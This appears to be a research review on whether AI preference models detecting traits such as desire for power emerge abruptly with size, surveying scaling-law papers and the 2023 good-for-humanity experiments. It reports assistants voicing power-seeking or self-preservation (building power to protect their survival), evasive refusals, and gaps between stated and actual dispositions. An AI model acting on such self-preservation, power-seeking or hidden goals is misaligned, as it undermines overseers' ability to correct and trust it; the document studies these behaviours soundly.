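The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell smoothly for most of the run, but dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million comparisons. At the same time, the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes as the weights change, spiked and quickly subsided. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences.

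The drop is a poor match for grokking. The model trained on each comparison only once, so it had no chance to memorise them first, and the smooth fall in loss before the drop shows that it was generalising to new comparisons from early on. If anything, the drop is more like the formation of induction heads.

Another experiment in the paper is relevant to whether the model really found a better representation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model saved after 5, 10 and 15 million comparisons. They report that the benefit was already substantial at 5 million and that objective test results kept improving with more forum training. They describe no special improvement between 10 and 15 million, when the drop happened. Three copies are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the drop made much practical difference.

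The drop may also have come from a run of easier comparisons in the training data, although that would not obviously cause the spike in the gradient. The paper shows the event only for the largest model. If the smaller models saw the same comparisons in the same order, their loss curves would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the drop can't account for the largest model's advantage on objective tests, because its loss on those tests had been falling with more data long before the drop.

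### Smooth gains from more comparisons

If preference models grok, they should improve sharply once they have enough comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a range that includes the 98,777 used in the 2023 experiments. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label pairs of responses to general prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels for one pass.

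To test a small reward model, they used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model graded the responses it picked. For a reward model trained on M comparisons, the best average grade closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M},$$

where a and b are constants. For ten reward models with 600 million parameters, this curve explained 99% of the variance in grades. It explained 97 to 99% for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers added enough noise to flip about a third of the labels, it still explained around 95%.

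The formula implies that about 85% of the gain between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by 100,000, so it predicts no large jump near the amount of data that Kundu and colleagues used. But the grades measured general response quality, and the reward models were smaller than the smallest trait preference model. A single trait could still show a jump, because an average over many kinds of prompt can hide abrupt gains on a few of them.

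### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Some newer reward models write an assessment of two responses and then name the better one, instead of scoring each one. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such models in three sizes, starting from both ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and versions already trained on the written reasoning of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives their average scores on three reward-model benchmarks, in per cent.

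| Starting point | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chat models | 73.9 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.2 | 79.6 | 81.5 |

The first series improves steadily. The second rises by about 10 points and then by 2, which on its own would look like a jump at 14 billion parameters. Both series use the same parameter counts, so the difference must come from how the models were prepared or from chance. Neither series shows that 14 billion parameters is a threshold for judging responses.

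Chen and colleagues describe an approximately linear trend in how much their training improved each of the ordinary chat models, as a percentage of its original score. They fitted a line to three points and extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters without training models of those sizes. Each size they trained is only about twice the previous one, so a large jump between 7 and 32 billion parameters should have been visible, but they could not have seen a jump above 32 billion.

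They also point out that older reward models did not always improve with size. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks, while the 20-billion-parameter version averaged 73.6%.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) covered smaller models more closely, with judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The judges compared short stories. Some judges answered directly and others reasoned first. The researchers trained them all on labels from a 32-billion-parameter reference model, itself trained on Reddit votes. They then used each judge to train a story-writing model and had the reference model rate its stories on the Elo scale, which is based on pairwise wins.

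These ratings rose fairly smoothly. A formula based on the logarithms of the judge's and writer's sizes explained about 95% of the variance across 16 combinations. Each doubling of the judge's size added about 136 Elo points for judges that answered directly and 116 for those that reasoned first. Each judge was at most 2.8 times the size of the next smaller one, so a jump as large as the one in 2023 would probably have been noticeable.

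The fit can't rule out smaller irregularities, because it uses six coefficients for 16 data points and the researchers trained each combination only once. For example, with a 4-billion-parameter writer, increasing the direct judge from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 46 points, while increasing it from 8 to 14 billion added 117. Among judges that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

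Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge did not always train a better writer. Judges that reasoned first agreed more often with the reference labels at every size, but those that answered directly produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. One 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, with the largest gain, from 71.5% to 79.2%, between steps 200 and 250. The version from step 250 trained a better writer than the more accurate version from step 300.

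So even a real jump in a preference model's win rate may not make it a correspondingly better reward. But this evidence depends heavily on the reference model's preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from writers trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred the story from the writer trained with the direct judge 42 times, close to an even split.

### Moral dilemmas across 75 chat models

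The study with the widest range of sizes used chat models, which answer questions instead of scoring responses. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, with an estimated 0.27 to 1,000 billion parameters, on dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone. The scenarios vary nine factors, such as the age of the people at risk and whether they are crossing legally.

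For each model, Takemoto estimated how much every factor changed its choices. He then calculated the distance D between these nine numbers and the corresponding numbers for people, which come from a survey with 40 million decisions. This is a continuous measure. For a model with S parameters, he found

$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A tenfold increase in size therefore reduces the distance by about 21%. Going from 52 to 175 billion parameters would reduce it by about 11%, which is far from a jump. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to human preferences, and the advantage was greater for small models.

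Despite including so many models, this study could easily miss a jump within one family. Size explained only about half of the variance, and individual models typically differed from the trend by around 20%, even after adjusting for model family and reasoning. That difference is nearly twice the change expected between 52 and 175 billion parameters. The sizes of the proprietary models are also estimates.

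Takemoto compared the power law with three other smooth curves and did not test a curve with a step in it. A logarithmic curve fitted almost as well, explaining 47% of the variance compared with 50% for the power law. The data support gradual improvement on average, but they don't show that each family improves gradually.

The dilemmas also differ from the trait tests in the skills they require. To agree with the average person about whom a car should spare, a model must weigh several considerations, and it can get slightly better at each one. Recognising a desire for power in a statement may be closer to a single skill. We would therefore expect a smoother curve for the dilemmas, even if some moral judgements depend on abilities that appear abruptly.

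### Self-reports that became accurate at 32 billion parameters

The later result that looks most like the 2023 jump concerns what models report about their own choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters to make choices that followed randomly generated preferences for different characters. They then checked whether the models' descriptions of those preferences matched the choices. They had not trained the models to give such descriptions.

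Even small models quickly learned to choose correctly, but only the largest showed signs of describing the preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored below zero on the accuracy of their descriptions. Since every size did well on the training task, the smaller models' poor descriptions can't be due to a general failure to learn. A 52-billion-parameter preference model could similarly have learned its comparisons well but failed to apply what it learned to short statements.

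The ability also arrived late in training. At checkpoint 1,000, a copy of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 for its choices but only about 0.25 for its descriptions. By checkpoint 3,000, the score for choices had risen to 0.92 and the score for descriptions to 0.83. When the researchers disabled parts of the model one layer at a time, the layers that changed its behaviour were five or six places earlier at checkpoint 3,000 than at checkpoint 1,000. This suggests that training had moved information about the preferences to where the model could use it in its descriptions.

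This result combines a difference between model sizes with a late improvement during training, which can't be seen together in the published 2023 results. It is not a replication, because the preferences were arbitrary and the models were choosing and describing rather than scoring other people's text. The size difference depended on the late improvement, since at checkpoint 1,000 there was little sign of the ability at 32 billion parameters either. If longer training would have produced the same change in the smaller models, 32 billion is a threshold only for the length of training used here.

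## What the jump shows about new capabilities

Even if the jump is real and would recur in new training runs scored on a fair measure, it would not by itself show what the 175-billion-parameter preference model could do that the 52-billion-parameter one could not. That depends on what the test items require and on how much the larger model could already do before its preference training.

### What a one-word answer requires

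The trait preference models trained on full replies, but most test items ask them to score a bare "Yes" or "No". Neither word expresses a desire for power by itself. Suppose a preference model simply added a score for the statement in the question to a score for the answer:

$$r(\text{statement}, \text{answer}) = f(\text{statement}) + g(\text{answer}).$$

The score for "No" minus the score for "Yes" is then g(No) − g(Yes) on every item, because the statement's score cancels. Such a model would always choose the same answer and would get half the items right in a balanced set. To do better, the model has to make its score for "Yes" depend on the statement's content.

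Training puts less pressure on this skill. Even a model that ignores the question can rate a reply that welcomes more influence below one that gladly leaves people in control. Some training questions invite a yes or a no, such as whether it is wrong to turn an AI off without its approval, so the models probably got some practice. But a full reply usually includes an explanation, which can reveal the trait.

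The largest model may therefore have become better at recognising the traits, or at connecting a one-word answer with the statement it endorses. The 52-billion-parameter model did reasonably well on risk-seeking and desire for power, which suggests that it could make that connection when the trait was easy to spot (unless it favoured one of the two words, which could have inflated its win rates). A desire to keep one's options open is harder to spot, since it can sound like ordinary prudence. If that difficulty was what held the smaller model back, the gain at 175 billion parameters was in recognising less obvious traits, which is close to what Kundu and colleagues claim.

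### An ability the feedback model already had

The main difficulty for that claim is that a model with 175 billion parameters already had some ability to tell the traits apart before any preference training. The feedback model was the same size as the largest preference model and had only been pre-trained, yet from a prompt alone it produced labels good enough to teach that preference model to detect the traits.

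Kundu and colleagues also built their preference models from pre-trained language models, so the largest one may well have started as the same network as the feedback model. In that case, preference training mostly turned a judgement the network could already make when prompted into a score it gives without prompting. That is useful, but a smaller change than learning to recognise a desire for power from scratch.

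The jump also comes exactly where the preference model becomes as large as its labeller. This could be a coincidence, but the match in size could plausibly matter. The labels depend on the distinctions a 175-billion-parameter network makes between two responses. A preference model of the same size probably makes similar distinctions, so it can fit the labels easily. A smaller one may lack some of them, and the labels that depend on those would effectively be noise for it. The jump would then show the size at which preference models match this particular labeller, and with a 52-billion-parameter labeller it might have come at 52 billion.

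Matching the labeller's size can't be sufficient, though. When the 175-billion-parameter model also wrote the responses, there was no marked jump, even with the same labeller and the same largest size of preference model. Matching the labeller's size doesn't seem necessary for every trait either, since the 52-billion-parameter model did well on three sets. Later studies have also successfully trained small reward models on labels from much larger models. Aouad and colleagues used a labeller with 70 billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues used one with 32 billion, and both saw fairly smooth improvement. But none of the models they trained was as large as its labeller, so they could not have seen a jump at the size where the two match.

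Earlier work at Anthropic shows that a smaller model can label more obvious harms well enough. Bai and colleagues used labels from a 52-billion-parameter model, and crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback. Using the model's probabilities as labels also worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. It is unknown whether a model of that size could label the five traits equally well.

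### Separating the explanations

Two experiments would do much to settle this. In one, researchers would repeat the 2023 training with a smaller feedback model. In the other, they would skip preference training and prompt the pre-trained models of all five sizes with the trait items, using the same principles and a few worked examples. The second would require no new training, because Anthropic already had a pre-trained model of each size.

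| Explanation of the jump | Preference models trained on a 52-billion-parameter labeller | Untrained models prompted with the trait items |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller networks can't recognise most of the traits | The 52-billion-parameter model stays weak | Weak up to 52 billion, good at 175 billion |
| A preference model has to match its labeller | The 52-billion-parameter model improves a good deal | Either result is possible |
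| Smaller networks recognise the traits, but preference training does not carry this over to the test | The 52-billion-parameter model probably stays weak | Good at 52 billion |

The first experiment has a possible confound, because a smaller feedback model may also produce worse labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) varied the size of a prompted labeller on a summarisation task. Its labels agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. Smaller labellers may do worse partly because they favour responses based on their position in the prompt. If a 52-billion-parameter labeller made many such errors, preference models of every size would perform worse and the experiment would reveal little about the effect of size. Researchers would have to check both sets of labels against human judgements, or drop the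 feedback model and have people label some of the comparisons.

Size seems to matter less once a labeller has been trained for the job. The 2026 paper *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to predict human preferences. Across these sizes, accuracy rose only from 63.5% to 67.1% on harmlessness and from 60.7% to 62.9% on summaries. The two studies used different models and data, so the contrast is only suggestive. But if training narrows the gap between sizes on ordinary preferences, the large gap that remained on the traits is even more surprising.

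A poor result from the prompted models would also need careful interpretation, because a 52-billion-parameter model that fails when it has to answer at once might succeed if it could reason first, or after a little training on the task. Bai and colleagues found that letting larger models reason step by step significantly improved their judgements of which response was more helpful, honest and harmless, and that averaging over five such attempts helped a little more.

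### How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested saved copies of the open language models OpenLLaMA (3, 7 and 13 billion parameters) on tasks such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Without fine-tuning, only the stronger copies beat chance. After a little fine-tuning on the task, weaker copies did too, and with more fine-tuning data, even weaker ones did.

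They describe this with two formulas. The first gives performance as a function of a model's pre-training loss L:

$$\text{performance} = A \max(E - L,\, 0) + B.$$

Here B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast performance then rises. The second formula, which they call an emergence law, says how E changes with the number D of fine-tuning examples:

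$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C,$$

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.8. A model that sees 5 examples in its prompt then needs a loss below about 1.88 to beat chance. With 500 fine-tuning examples it needs a loss below 2.11, and with 50,000 a loss below 2.34. A model whose loss is 2.2 would look incapable in the first two tests and capable in the third, although its pre-training was the same each time.

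This makes it hard to say that an ability "requires" a certain size without saying how much training on the task the model has had. It also makes the 2023 result more puzzling, since the 52-billion-parameter preference model still lagged on six of the nine sets. The 175-billion-parameter feedback model could judge the traits from a prompt alone, and fine-tuning usually lets weaker models succeed, so one might expect a somewhat smaller preference model trained on 98,777 comparisons to do so too.

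The prompted ability may appear only just below 175 billion parameters, so that even a large shift toward smaller models wouldn't bring it down to 52 billion. Or the comparisons may have been the wrong kind of training. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on the same task that they tested, whereas the trait preference models were tested in a new format. Fine-tuning the 52-billion-parameter model on a few hundred of the Yes-or-No items and testing it on the rest would help to check these explanations. If it then did well, it probably had most of the ability before the fine-tuning.

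Nobody knows quite why fine-tuning has this effect. Snell and colleagues leave open whether it brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that further pre-training would have produced anyway. A weak model that passes after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence against a fixed size threshold, but weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

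The emergence law can also be used to forecast. Snell and colleagues fitted it only to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which performed at or very near chance without fine-tuning, then extrapolated to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. On all four tasks they tried, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

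That is impressive, but an error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. In a further test on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none. Snell and colleagues predicted that models trained in the same way would start to improve once their loss fell about another 0.15 nats, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats amounts to a factor of nearly three in size, not much less than the gap between 52 and 175 billion. Nobody can check the forecast, because no Llama 2 model is that large.

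The method also can't predict very far ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K, it predicted the starting point from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation, but on a test of common sense and one of grammar, it needed models trained with about half. If Anthropic trained its two largest models on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 3.4 times as much computation. Models of up to 52 billion parameters would then have been enough to forecast the trait jump if the traits behaved like MMLU, but not if they behaved like the grammar test.

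Training data can also change the point at which improvement begins. The second version of OpenLLaMA differs from the first only in its training text, and it began to improve on MMLU earlier, at a higher loss on a common set of web pages. The emergence law predicted this order correctly. So even a successful forecast of the trait jump would apply only to one pre-training recipe.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of performance on specific tasks as a challenge, even with carefully constructed measures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates, for a given amount of computation, the upper range of performance that models reach after further training. This may be more useful to a developer than one model's score.

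Some jumps may be predictable because the underlying improvement is gradual. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) starts from a smooth law for how often the right token is among a model's top few choices, and derives a sharp rise on tasks that need many right tokens in a row. This argument, like a similar one by Schaeffer and colleagues, does little to explain jumps on tasks with one-word answers.

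The best recent forecasts predict when an ability will appear during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. In each run, the attention head that tracks the previous token formed before the induction head that depends on it. The earlier head's formation time almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and typically gave 975 steps of warning, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

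Howe then built an artificial language in which attention to the previous token is useful for a reason other than induction. The warning now went off in all ten runs where the model had no way to learn induction. Requiring a second signal at the same time removed these false alarms. This is one researcher's preprint on very small models, and its forecasts are about later stages of training, not larger models. Still, preference models could produce the same kind of false alarm. A component that responds to words about power might form in a small model for many reasons, so its presence would not show that the model is about to detect a desire for power.

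Chance limits any forecast of this kind. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. If the traits also emerge this way, the best forecast for a single 175-billion-parameter model would be a probability.

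### Whether better detection changed behaviour

Kundu and colleagues trained three assistants from the same starting point for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, each against a different preference model. The first preference model learned only from the good-for-humanity labels. The second also learned from 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness. The third, included for comparison, learned from helpfulness data and labels about conventional harm.

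To test for the traits, the researchers chose 65 questions that their fully trained helpful assistant had repeatedly answered badly. Each assistant answered every question 17 times, and the best trait preference model scored the answers. Both good-for-humanity assistants expressed much less desire for things like power than the other assistants. For instance, on the question about protecting something essential to its survival, the typical answer from the assistant trained on conventional harm included building up its own power to deter others. The assistant trained on both good-for-humanity and helpfulness labels said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

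The researchers picked questions that the original helpful assistant had failed, which makes it look worse than it would on a random sample. That doesn't obviously favour the good-for-humanity assistants over the one trained on conventional harm, so the comparison between those is fairer.

The scoring is a bigger worry. The trait preference model used as the judge and the preference models used to train the two assistants all learned from the same feedback model's labels, on responses from the same 6.4-billion-parameter model. If those labels favoured a certain kind of disclaimer, the assistants could have learned to produce it and the judge to reward it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found a similar bias in language models used as judges, which favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The link between judge and assistants in the 2023 experiments is less direct, so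 the size of any bias is hard to guess.

Evasion could also have raised the scores. At first, when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, the assistant trained only on good-for-humanity labels chose immortality. After 250 steps, it said it could not answer questions about preferences. It may have stopped stating a desire only because it no longer discussed the subject.

The results on multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI do not depend on a preference model's scores. The good-for-humanity assistants were significantly less likely to choose answers that expressed a wish for power, survival or wealth, or a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. This makes it unlikely that the improvement was purely due to the judge's bias. On most of the other question sets, including those on accepting correction from people, they did about as well as the other assistants.

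Crowdworkers also compared the assistants, but on helpfulness and conventional harmlessness, not the traits. They rated the assistant trained on both kinds of labels about as helpful as the one trained on conventional harm, and nearly as harmless. Their ratings of the assistant trained only on good-for-humanity labels fell steadily for helpfulness and eventually for harmlessness, because the crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers. A separate model that rated harmfulness from 0 to 4 ranked this same assistant the most harmless of the three, so the harmlessness ranking depended on how each measure scored refusals.

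These experiments can't show whether the jump in detection produced a jump in behaviour, because every assistant and preference model in them had 175 billion parameters. They didn't include an assistant trained against the 52-billion-parameter preference model for comparison. Such an assistant might be better than the win rates suggest, because a preference model scores full replies during reinforcement learning.

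### Stated desires and actual dispositions

Detecting a stated desire is also different from detecting a disposition, which is what a model would tend to do given the chance. The trait tests and the reinforcement-learning results both cover only what assistants say. Kundu and colleagues note that removing the outward signs of a trait may not make a system reliably safer, especially if more capable systems can distinguish stated objectives from hidden ones.

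Later studies suggest that language models' self-descriptions are often a poor guide to their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then behavioural tasks. The self-descriptions were stable, but on most tasks they pointed in the direction expected from human subjects only about 45 to 57% of the time, which is close to chance. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire statements closely to realistic scenarios and tested 25 models on four traits, but the self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly.

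*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that, on one trait related to helpfulness, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with another language model's ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. Someone relying only on the language model's ratings would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The 2023 trait scores also came from a model, and there are no human ratings to check them against.

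The gap may be partly due to how the tests were done. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies collected self-reports and tested behaviour in separate sessions, often using broad personality scales that have limited power to predict behaviour. It argues that self-reports do predict behaviour under some conditions, and compares specific questions with broad ones and a single session with separate ones. A statement such as "I would not resist being shut down" is fairly specific, so it may be more informative than a general personality score.

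These studies cover ordinary traits, not a desire for power, so it is uncertain how far they apply. A direct test would give assistants tasks in which extra access or control would help, record what they do, and compare it with what they say. Preference models of each size could then score the records. The 2023 training data consist of answers to questions, so even the largest preference model might miss an attempt to gain power that the assistant never mentioned.
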